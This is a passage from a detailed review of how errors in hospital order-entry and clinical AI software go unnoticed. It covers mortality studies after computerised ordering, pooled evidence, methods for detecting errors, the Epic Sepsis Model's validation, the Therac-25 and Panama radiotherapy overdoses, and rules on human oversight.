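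The hospitals prepared very differently. Pittsburgh had no order sets for intensive care when it switched over and developed them only afterwards, according to a passage from Han's article quoted in LinuxMedNews' *Increased mortality after CPOE implementation* (2005). Staff from Seattle and Pittsburgh then worked out together what had gone wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011) reports that Seattle responded by preparing standard order sets, keeping a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer, and urging doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Stanford began its project a month after Han's article appeared. Longhurst said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the hospital tracked 32 indicators for its board and included deaths because of what had happened in Pittsburgh.

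Hospitals usually buy these systems to reduce drug errors, but such errors do not seem to explain the changes in deaths. LinuxMedNews reports that injuries from drugs fell in Pittsburgh, but more children died. At Stanford, fewer children died, although harm from drugs did not change significantly. Longhurst suspects that speed mattered more. Pittsburgh's doctors used to write orders for a transferred child before the child arrived, but under the new system they had to wait until the child was in the building. With Stanford's new system, staff gave urgent drugs about 20 per cent sooner after they were ordered.

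This explanation is plausible but untested. *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls* (Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner, 2006), a commentary on the Pittsburgh study, pointed out that Han's team had described delays without measuring them. If delays did cause the deaths, most of the delays were probably not silent errors, because a nurse waiting for a drug knows she is waiting. The Pittsburgh figures matter for judging whether order entry is safe, but they provide little evidence of how often it misleads people.

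### What else changed

Each of these studies compared a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at about the same time could have produced the result. In a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) counted five changes in Pittsburgh, including order entry. The hospital had also stopped accepting orders for children who had not yet arrived, moved the dispensing of drugs to a central pharmacy, had doctors write orders further away from nurses, and changed people's roles. Some of these changes were part of introducing the software, but a hospital could have introduced the same software without centralising its pharmacy.

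The study's timing is another problem. Han's team studied the 18 months from October 2001 to March 2003. The five months with the new system ran from November to March, while the earlier period covered a full year. If transferred children are sicker in winter in ways that the adjustment missed, some of the extra deaths were unrelated to the new system.

Stanford had the opposite difficulty, because several of its other changes should have saved lives. The hospital adjusted staffing in intensive care, started a training programme for new nurses and set up rapid response teams, which go to patients who are getting worse. Longhurst called the result a correlation, not cause and effect. He also said his team had decided to write it up after watching the death rate drop for more than a year. Hospitals that saw no change had less reason to publish, so the published studies probably show larger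 changes than the average hospital saw.

In Relias Media's news report *Study*, Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, called for quality control like that for medicines and said that until then the technology was "not ready for prime time". Ammenwerth, Talmon, Ash and colleagues, in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (2006), thought that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies differed too much in design and circumstances to contradict each other, and warned against generalising from either. Longhurst's view is that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". The three hospitals fit that view, since they used the same company's product and got different results. But they also differed in their patients, their staff and the years in which they made the change, and three hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of implementation.

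A fairer comparison is possible within one hospital. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, researchers introduce the new system to every ward in a random order. During the rollout, they can compare wards that have the system with wards still waiting for it, in the same month and under the same management. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system on paediatric prescribing errors* describes such a trial at a children's hospital. Over the first 70 days, the total rate of prescribing errors barely changed, but errors with the potential to injure a child rose by 62 per cent. A year later, the total rate was 36 per cent lower than with paper prescribing, and errors with high-risk drugs were down by a third.

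The early rise is the better supported of these results, because by the one-year sample every ward had the system and that figure is again a comparison with the past. The trial also recorded very few actual injuries. Still, a dangerous start followed by improvement would fit Longhurst's statement that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all came in the first three months. Han's team had also suggested that they might have caught a period of adjustment. Such a start is not inevitable. *Patient safety found to be unaffected by disruption of switching to electronic* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that Harvard researchers studying a varied group of American hospitals that installed new record systems in 2011 and 2012 found fears of more errors and deaths largely unfounded.

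### The pooled evidence

*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of the overall effect in adults, pooled from studies that compared order entry with paper. It separates *medication errors*, which were mistakes in prescribing or giving a drug that could have hurt somebody, from *preventable adverse drug events*, which were injuries caused by those mistakes. The distinction matters because most errors do no harm. In one study of six hospitals, about a fifth led to an injury.

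With computerised order entry, preventable injuries occurred at 0.47 times the rate with paper orders (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71), and medication errors at 0.46 times (0.35 to 0.60). The injury figure draws on six studies and the error figure on 16. All six found fewer injuries, and leaving out any one of them made little difference. In two of the studies, errors rose while injuries fell. Nuckols and her co-authors suggest that the computer may have added harmless mistakes, such as duplicate orders, while preventing dangerous ones, or that it made errors easier to find.

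These impressive results come from weak studies. Thirteen of the 16 were before-and-after comparisons, with the same weakness as the studies at the three children's hospitals, and pooling does not remove a shared weakness. Their results also ranged from an 84 per cent fall in errors to a doubling. In the four hospital-wide introductions, the pooled ratio was 0.78, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.70, so the evidence of fewer errors is much less secure for the way most hospitals now use order entry.

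The reviewers left out studies of children, who make up only 6 per cent of hospital patients, and did not count drugs given at the wrong time, because a late dose is usually harmless. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the results do not cover late doses given to children, which may be what went wrong in Pittsburgh.

The methods researchers used to find errors may also have made computerised ordering look safer than it was. Seven of the 16 studies used pharmacists' routine checks of orders. These checks seldom catch a sensible prescription for the wrong patient, so they tend to miss the mistakes that computerised ordering adds. Nuckols and colleagues found larger improvements in the studies that relied on pharmacists' checks than in those with more thorough methods. The difference could be due to chance, but larger improvements would be expected if the checks were missing those mistakes.

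Newer reviews all find that electronic systems help, but their estimates of the benefit differ. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions to reduce medication*, published in December 2025, pooled only randomised trials and found 15 per cent fewer medication errors, where Nuckols's team had found 54 per cent fewer. Part of the gap probably comes from the better design, which excluded non-randomised studies. Another part may arise because many of these trials compared decision support with usual care, which in a modern hospital may already include a computer.

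*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary* sorted 54 study results on deaths into 23 significant falls, 29 with no clear effect and two significant rises. If the systems made no difference and researchers published everything, chance should produce one or two significant results in each direction. That is enough to explain the two rises but far too few to explain the 23 falls. Improvements in medicine over the same years could account for some of the falls, and selective publication for others. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* attributes the lack of negative results in an earlier review to publication bias.

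The evidence from children's hospitals is more mixed. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* covers 15 studies of electronic prescribing and children's medication errors. Errors fell in 13 of them, significantly in nine, and rose slightly in the other two. But AHRQ summarises a study of hospitalised children in which fewer serious errors reached patients but injuries from drugs did not decrease. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not decrease either, although the system had features designed to prevent them.

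The economists Freedman, Lin and Prince (2015) examined hospital adoption of electronic records in *Information Technology and Patient Health*. They concluded that the records improved patient safety through decision support, not through better coordination of care, and that decision support helped more with simple cases than with complicated ones. This agrees with the hospital fieldwork, in which many of the lost orders came from poor communication.

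### Why nobody knows how common silent errors are

All of these totals depend on somebody detecting the error or the injury. Hospitals learn about most mistakes through incident reports, which staff file only when they notice that something has gone wrong. Incident reports alone detect between 0.2 and 6 per cent of drug-related events, according to a figure cited by Nuckols and her colleagues. Ten reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 170 to 5,000 events, and the proportion detected is presumably lower still for silent errors.

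Incident reports also lack a denominator, the number of times an error could have happened. If one hospital files 40 reports of wrong-patient orders in a year and another files 10, the first may have a worse system, or it may handle four times as many orders or have staff who are more willing to admit mistakes. A hospital that gets better at noticing errors will file more reports and so appear to become more dangerous.

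Hospitals can use lists of error types, such as the 22 risks that Koppel's team identified, to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often each error occurs. Looking back on the field in 2016, Ash, Berg and Coiera attributed the shortage of figures to research methods. Most researchers had used incident reports or patients' charts, and few had done detailed observation. A reviewer who reads a chart sees the same record that misled the staff, so the chart may look in order even if it lists a drug that the doctor meant for another patient.

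According to AHRQ PSNet's *Problems with health information technology and their effects on care delivery* (2018), the 2017 systematic review by Kim, Coiera and Magrabi found that studies describing safety problems with health computing consisted mostly of qualitative data and case reports. The reviewers proposed following each problem along an "information value chain" from a person's use of the technology to the outcome for the patient. Some errors are stopped at each link. A doctor may misread a screen but still decide correctly, a nurse may intercept a bad decision, or the patient may tolerate the wrong drug. To estimate the injury rate from the error rate, researchers would need to know how many errors get past each link, and for silent errors they seldom know even the error rate.

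Reviewing every order, including the correct ones, gives the total needed to calculate an error rate. For *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors in*, research pharmacists examined all 35,322 medication orders from selected admissions to a children's hospital, just after the introduction of order entry and again one and four years later. They could therefore see whether error rates changed. Such reviews are expensive, and they still depend on a pharmacist being able to tell from the record that an order is wrong.

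Counting deaths avoids that dependence, but deaths have so many other causes that a small increase is hard to detect. Suppose that one patient in 100 dies in hospital, and that silent errors in a new system kill one more in every 10,000. Researchers would need about 15 million admissions with the system and 15 million without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In a country with 30 million admissions a year, those errors would kill 3,000 people annually, and a study of a few hospitals would be too small to detect them.

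### A trial that counted what the readers missed

Benefits and harms are both easier to measure in breast screening, because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. A Swedish trial called MASAI, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or with the support of an AI program. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the work of reading the images by 44 per cent.

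Those figures would not show whether radiologists had come to rely on the program, in which case they might have found more of the cancers it was good at recognising and missed more of the others. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a rise of up to 18 per cent.

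Interval cancers are an independent check because counting them does not depend on anyone rereading the image or admitting a mistake. Some start after the screening, but random assignment should spread these evenly between the groups. However, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers may have been tumours that the next screening would have found, or tumours so slow that they would never have troubled the woman. The trial did not measure the second possibility, called overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

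Unlike a cancer that a radiologist missed, which keeps growing until someone finds it, an ordering error may never be discovered. A patient given a neighbour's sedative, for example, may sleep badly and go home without anyone noticing the mistake. Randomisation is feasible for ordering systems too, as the stepped-wedge trial and Strom's experiment with the warfarin alert showed.

### What each side can claim

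Those who stress the benefits can argue that order entry probably prevents more drug injuries in adults than it causes. Suppose that paper orders injure 100 patients and researchers find every one. With the improvement that Nuckols and her colleagues found, they would find 47 with order entry. For new errors to cancel that improvement, researchers would have to miss another 53 injuries, more than half of the total. That seems unlikely, because an injured patient usually has symptoms even when the cause is hidden.

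The smaller estimate from randomised trials is more open to the same doubt. A fall from 100 recorded errors to 85 could be explained entirely by researchers missing 15 of every 100 errors made with the new system. That is quite possible, because the estimate covers errors rather than injuries, and many errors cause no symptoms.

Those who stress new harms can therefore say that the size of the benefit is uncertain and that the usual methods of counting overstate it. They can also point to evidence of added danger in the first weeks after a change, which is stronger than the evidence for most other claims in this dispute. The Pittsburgh study does not prove that order entry kills children. But Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized*, wrote that problems of the kind Han's team described were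 "all too common" elsewhere, and few of the hospitals that had them had counted their deaths.

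## What brings silent errors to light

A hospital does not have to wait for a death or an incident report to find a silent error. It can measure the treatment a patient receives, search the computer's records for signs of trouble, or enter dangerous orders for invented patients and see whether the computer objects. Each method finds some errors and misses others:

| Method | What goes in | What it can catch | What it misses |
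|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the dose | Readings from a detector on the patient or in a tank of water | A dose that differs from the expected one, whatever the cause | A wrong prescription, correctly delivered |
| System logs | A record of each action, with its time and user | Unusual patterns, and the events before an accident | What the user meant to do |
| Retract and reorder | Orders cancelled and re-entered within minutes | Wrong-patient orders that the clinician noticed | Wrong-patient orders that nobody noticed |
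| Simulated orders | Invented patients and dangerous prescriptions | Missing alerts | Alerts that staff ignore, and orders that get lost |
| Outside tests of a prediction model | The model's scores and the diagnoses of all patients | Missed cases and false alarms | Cases that nobody ever diagnosed |

### Measuring the treatment itself

Between August 2000 and March 2001, the National Oncologic Institute in Panama City overdosed 28 radiotherapy patients with a machine that was working properly. The hospital used planning software to calculate how long the beam should stay on. Staff shielded healthy tissue by placing blocks in the beam, and the software allowed at most four. When a doctor wanted five, staff found they could enter several blocks as if they were one. The software accepted this, but at least one way of entering the data produced a treatment time about twice the correct length.

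Patients received between 20 and 100 per cent more radiation than prescribed. Some developed early symptoms, but the staff did not realise how serious these were, and the error continued for months. By September 2005, 23 of the 28 patients had died, 18 of them because of the radiation. The software contributed to the accident by accepting data it could not handle and displaying the result without a warning. Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed the accident to human error, which is therefore an incomplete explanation, and a court convicted two of the hospital's physicists.

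The staff in Panama had not tested the new method of entering blocks. They could have worked out one treatment time by hand, or aimed the beam at a tank of water and measured the dose. Radiotherapy departments can also measure the dose on the patient, with a small detector on the skin where the beam enters. The detector measures the radiation directly, so it checks the planning software independently. This measurement could have shown a doubled dose at the first session. If a course has 25 equal sessions and staff correct a doubled dose after the first, the patient receives 4 per cent too much radiation overall, instead of 100 per cent.

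The method is less useful when a single exposure can kill. At Tyler, a detector on the first patient's back would not have saved him, but it might have protected the second. At Kennestone, it could have shown within minutes whether the machine had delivered an overdose, which AECL disputed for months. The detector must also be able to measure an extreme dose, which Fritz Hager's first instrument could not. Because a detector measures the dose at only one point on the skin, it can miss a beam that is slightly off target elsewhere. Most hospital care has no equivalent check. A blood test can show how much of certain drugs a patient has absorbed, but no instrument can detect that a doctor's order for a scan went astray.

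### Logs

The Therac-25 kept no log of its actions. Leveson reported in 2017 that such logs had become common but collected so much data that people struggled to spot a problem until after a serious accident.

Hospital record systems log the clinician, patient and time of every order. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined a large American health system where clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018. They cancelled 385,965 of these within half an hour, or more than 1,000 a day. A quick cancellation often means somebody made a mistake. In an earlier study by Ross Koppel and others, 66 per cent of the drug orders that clinicians stopped within 45 minutes had been inappropriate.

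A log can show that a clinician cancelled an order, but not why. The VA's heparin fault affected only how the screen displayed cancellations, so a log would presumably have recorded them correctly even if the screen was misleading. Somebody would have had to compare the time of each cancellation with the time the nurse stopped the drip to find the fault. Logs are therefore most useful to people who are already looking for a particular kind of error.

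### Orders cancelled and entered again

The *retract and reorder* method searches the log for one such error, an order for the wrong patient. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for Mrs Jones at 10.00, cancels it at 10.03 and orders it for Mrs James at 10.04. The doctor probably opened the wrong record. The search finds every case in which a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes and places it for a different patient within the next 10. To check the method, researchers telephoned clinicians soon after these events to ask what had happened. According to *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), 76.2 per cent of the events were real wrong-patient errors.

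Spector and colleagues counted 11,537 wrong-patient events in their 2018 data, allowing a longer time, 30 minutes, for the cancellation. If about three-quarters were real errors, clinicians in that one health system caught themselves ordering for the wrong patient about 24 times a day. This agrees with Joan Ash's observation that such mistakes are routine.

Somebody noticed all of these errors, so none stayed silent. Researchers use them as a guide to the silent ones, assuming that both kinds have the same causes. Spector and colleagues say that such near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient. At that ratio, the health system would have had about 88 undetected wrong-patient orders a year, or more if the ratio is lower. But the ratio comes from patient safety in general, and nobody has measured it for these orders.

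The retract-and-reorder search also requires the same clinician to cancel and re-enter the order. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken drug orders, and the search would have missed those. Some hospitals instead ask whoever cancels an order to choose a reason, such as "error". This finds more kinds of mistake, but people often choose the wrong reason. In one study, the reason "wrong patient" was correct less than half the time.

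When researchers interviewed clinicians within hours of these events, 80.6 per cent of the wrong-patient orders had followed an interruption. Only 10.6 per cent were juxtaposition errors, or clicks on the adjacent name, which early surveys and focus groups had blamed. The interviews are better evidence than a survey because the clinicians were describing a particular recent event. They may still understate juxtaposition errors, since a doctor may never notice a misclick but may soon notice the wrong record is open when returning to a half-finished task.

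The method also detects enough events for large trials. An American federal guide had recommended that clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. In a randomised trial covering 12.1 million orders, this restriction did not reduce wrong-patient errors compared with letting clinicians open up to four records. But clinicians who could open four usually had only one open when they placed an order, so the trial could have missed a benefit from the restriction.

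Researchers know much less about how people catch these mistakes. Garrod and colleagues found only scattered reports. Doctors usually caught mistakes by rereading an order after signing it. Nurses caught them when an order did not fit the patient's condition or when an expected task was missing from their list.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit founded by large employers, runs a test that reveals missing alerts. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live record system, with their ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then prescribes drugs that would harm them and records whether the system shows an alert. Experts based nearly all the dangerous orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many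 alerts for these, so a hospital cannot pass by warning about everything.

Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, point out that ordinary software testing misses errors that appear only under real clinical conditions. The Leapfrog test goes part of the way towards solving this, because it examines each hospital's system with the settings that its staff actually use. The results up to 2018 come from Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*:

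| Dangerous orders that produced a warning | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, which use facts such as age, diagnosis or test results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

A doctor who has seen the computer catch nearly every allergy might reasonably expect it to also flag orders for drugs that are dangerous because of a patient's disease. In 2018 it gave no warning for two-thirds of such orders. The test therefore measures how often a missing alert is misleading, which users cannot find out for themselves.

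More recent scores average about 75 per cent, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). The long-term trend is hard to interpret. Only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018, and the organisers later changed the scoring and dropped the allergy questions because hospitals did so well on them. Hospitals volunteer for the test, so those that do not take it may perform worse.

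Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of hospitals met its standard for computerised ordering in 2025, up from 66 per cent in 2018. But Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the pass mark for adult and general hospitals at warnings for 60 per cent of the dangerous orders, so a hospital can meet the standard with a system that fails to flag two in five of them.

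Much of the problem comes from how hospitals set up their software. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial database that generates drug alerts, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94 per cent. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 averaged 65.7 per cent, with scores ranging from 24.2 to 100 per cent. For drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, the product scored 100 per cent and the hospitals scored 22 per cent. The hospitals also missed nearly a fifth of the orders that could have killed the patient.

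Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company benefits from a finding that its customers are responsible. The wide range of scores still supports the finding, since some hospitals got full marks with the same product. But hospitals have a good reason to switch some alerts off, because unimportant alerts can cause alert fatigue.

The test cannot show whether doctors heed the alerts, because it stops when an alert appears. It also does not cover prescriptions for the wrong patient or orders that never arrive. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5 per cent increase in score. Better alerts probably account for some of this difference, but the figure is too large to take literally. If it applied everywhere, the rise in average scores since 2009 would have prevented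 about 17 injuries per 100 admissions.

### A fault that no single clinician could see

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, released it in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a risk score from each patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it.

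Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared its scores with what had happened in 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in 2021:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Its correct alerts often came too late or were unnecessary. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was useful.

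Sánchez argues that clinicians could not have recognised this, because they see alerts for one patient at a time. In 100 typical stays at Michigan, a doctor would have seen about 18 alerts, 2 of them correct. She would have noticed the false alarms, but might have accepted them in exchange for early warning of a deadly condition. About 7 of the 100 patients would have developed sepsis, 4 or 5 of them without an alert. These missed cases were harder to notice, because the doctor saw a patient getting sicker and had no reason to think about an alert that had not appeared. To calculate how many cases the model missed, someone had to list every patient with sepsis from a source other than the alerts, and then look up their scores.

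Epic's own tests had given better results, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because of that suspicion and appear to have predicted the disease.

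Epic released a second version in 2022 that no longer has these faults and that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, and the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

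The new version still gives mostly false alerts. When the researchers set it to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It also cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught there from 60 to about 42 per cent.

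Outside tests of this kind can also miss errors. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so neither the model nor the researchers could identify a patient whose sepsis nobody had recognised. An alert may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that made it look correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. They did not study whether the model saves lives.

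An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that critical studies had mostly examined the company's older models, and cited the 2026 test as independent confirmation of the new one. The reply is fair about the product, but many hospitals have not switched to the new model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Wong and colleagues.

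Other faults are equally hard for a doctor to notice while treating patients. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a measure of illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, it selected too few Black patients. No doctor could have discovered this from one patient's score, but the auditors found it by comparing the scores of 49,618 patients with how ill the patients were.

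### Rules that rely on human oversight

Leveson's point about the Therac-25 was that operators can check a machine only if they have a way to detect its errors. This also applies to the sepsis model. The doctors who used it had no way to detect its errors, because that required totals that only the hospital or the company could compile.

Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on the person at the screen. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

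In the United States, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance explaining this condition, the FDA cited automation bias as a particular danger in urgent decisions, when clinicians have little time for review, and classed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA replaced this guidance with a more permissive version, which relaxes the rules for some software that gives a single recommendation.

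These rules help with errors that a person can see in a single case. A doctor who can review the basis for a warning may notice that it rests on another patient's blood test. But reviewing the basis for one sepsis score cannot show a doctor that the model misses two-thirds of cases, even if the doctor knows about automation bias. The AI Act partly addresses this by also requiring high-risk systems to keep logs and developers to monitor their products after sale. Those duties are closer to what Leveson asks for than awareness of automation bias is.

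Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for silent errors, such as a list of the facts that raised a patient's score or a highlighted part of an image. Sánchez points out that most of these explanations are approximations that another program produces after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore make doctors trust the software more without helping them recognise its mistakes. Borycki and colleagues, however, count a lack of explanation among the safety problems of medical AI, because users who do not understand a system cannot judge it. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither review offers good evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors.

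The evidence for training is no better. Wrong advice misled even the physicians trained in AI in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, which had no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez suggests that hospitals should track how often clinicians disagree with the software and regularly test how well they perform without it. Either measure could reveal growing dependence that individual doctors would not notice, though no one has yet shown that tracking either one makes patients safer.

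### Which lessons of the Therac-25 took hold

Leveson reviewed the lessons of the Therac-25 thirty years after the accidents and found that the industry had adopted few of them. Logs were the clearest improvement. She praised the FDA's response once it understood the accidents, but called its later follow-through weak. She wrote that the FDA emphasized reporting radiotherapy machine accidents more than preventing them.

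Leveson saw little progress on the main engineering lesson. Manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons still often replaced physical interlocks with software, and software often controlled any physical backups they kept. Companies still assumed that software was safe because an earlier product had used it, as AECL had done with code from the Therac-20. Many still wrote their safety requirements after designing the software.

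Radiation overdoses had also continued. Leveson cites a series of newspaper articles from 2010 and says many more accidents had happened since. In some, operators could not see or react to the machine's error messages, and then took the blame.

Her article is a short commentary by an experienced investigator and does not count accidents or compare their rate with that of the 1980s. Hospitals may give far more radiotherapy than they did then, so continuing accidents do not prove that each treatment is as dangerous as before. Her criticism of engineering practice does not depend on the rate, and newer work on hospital software supports it. Classen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that record systems were largely unregulated for safety. They also noted that health care rarely tests the safety of software in actual use, although a US Institute of Medicine committee had recommended such testing years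 earlier.

Leveson also argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, in which designers specified the wrong behaviour or failed to foresee a situation. The Therac-25 is only a partial example, since both of its known faults included plain programming mistakes. The overdoses in Panama fit her argument better. The software worked for up to four separate blocks, and its designers had apparently not considered what should happen if someone entered several as one. Testing the program against its specification might have found nothing wrong, but measuring the dose in a tank of water would have revealed the error even if no one had foreseen it.
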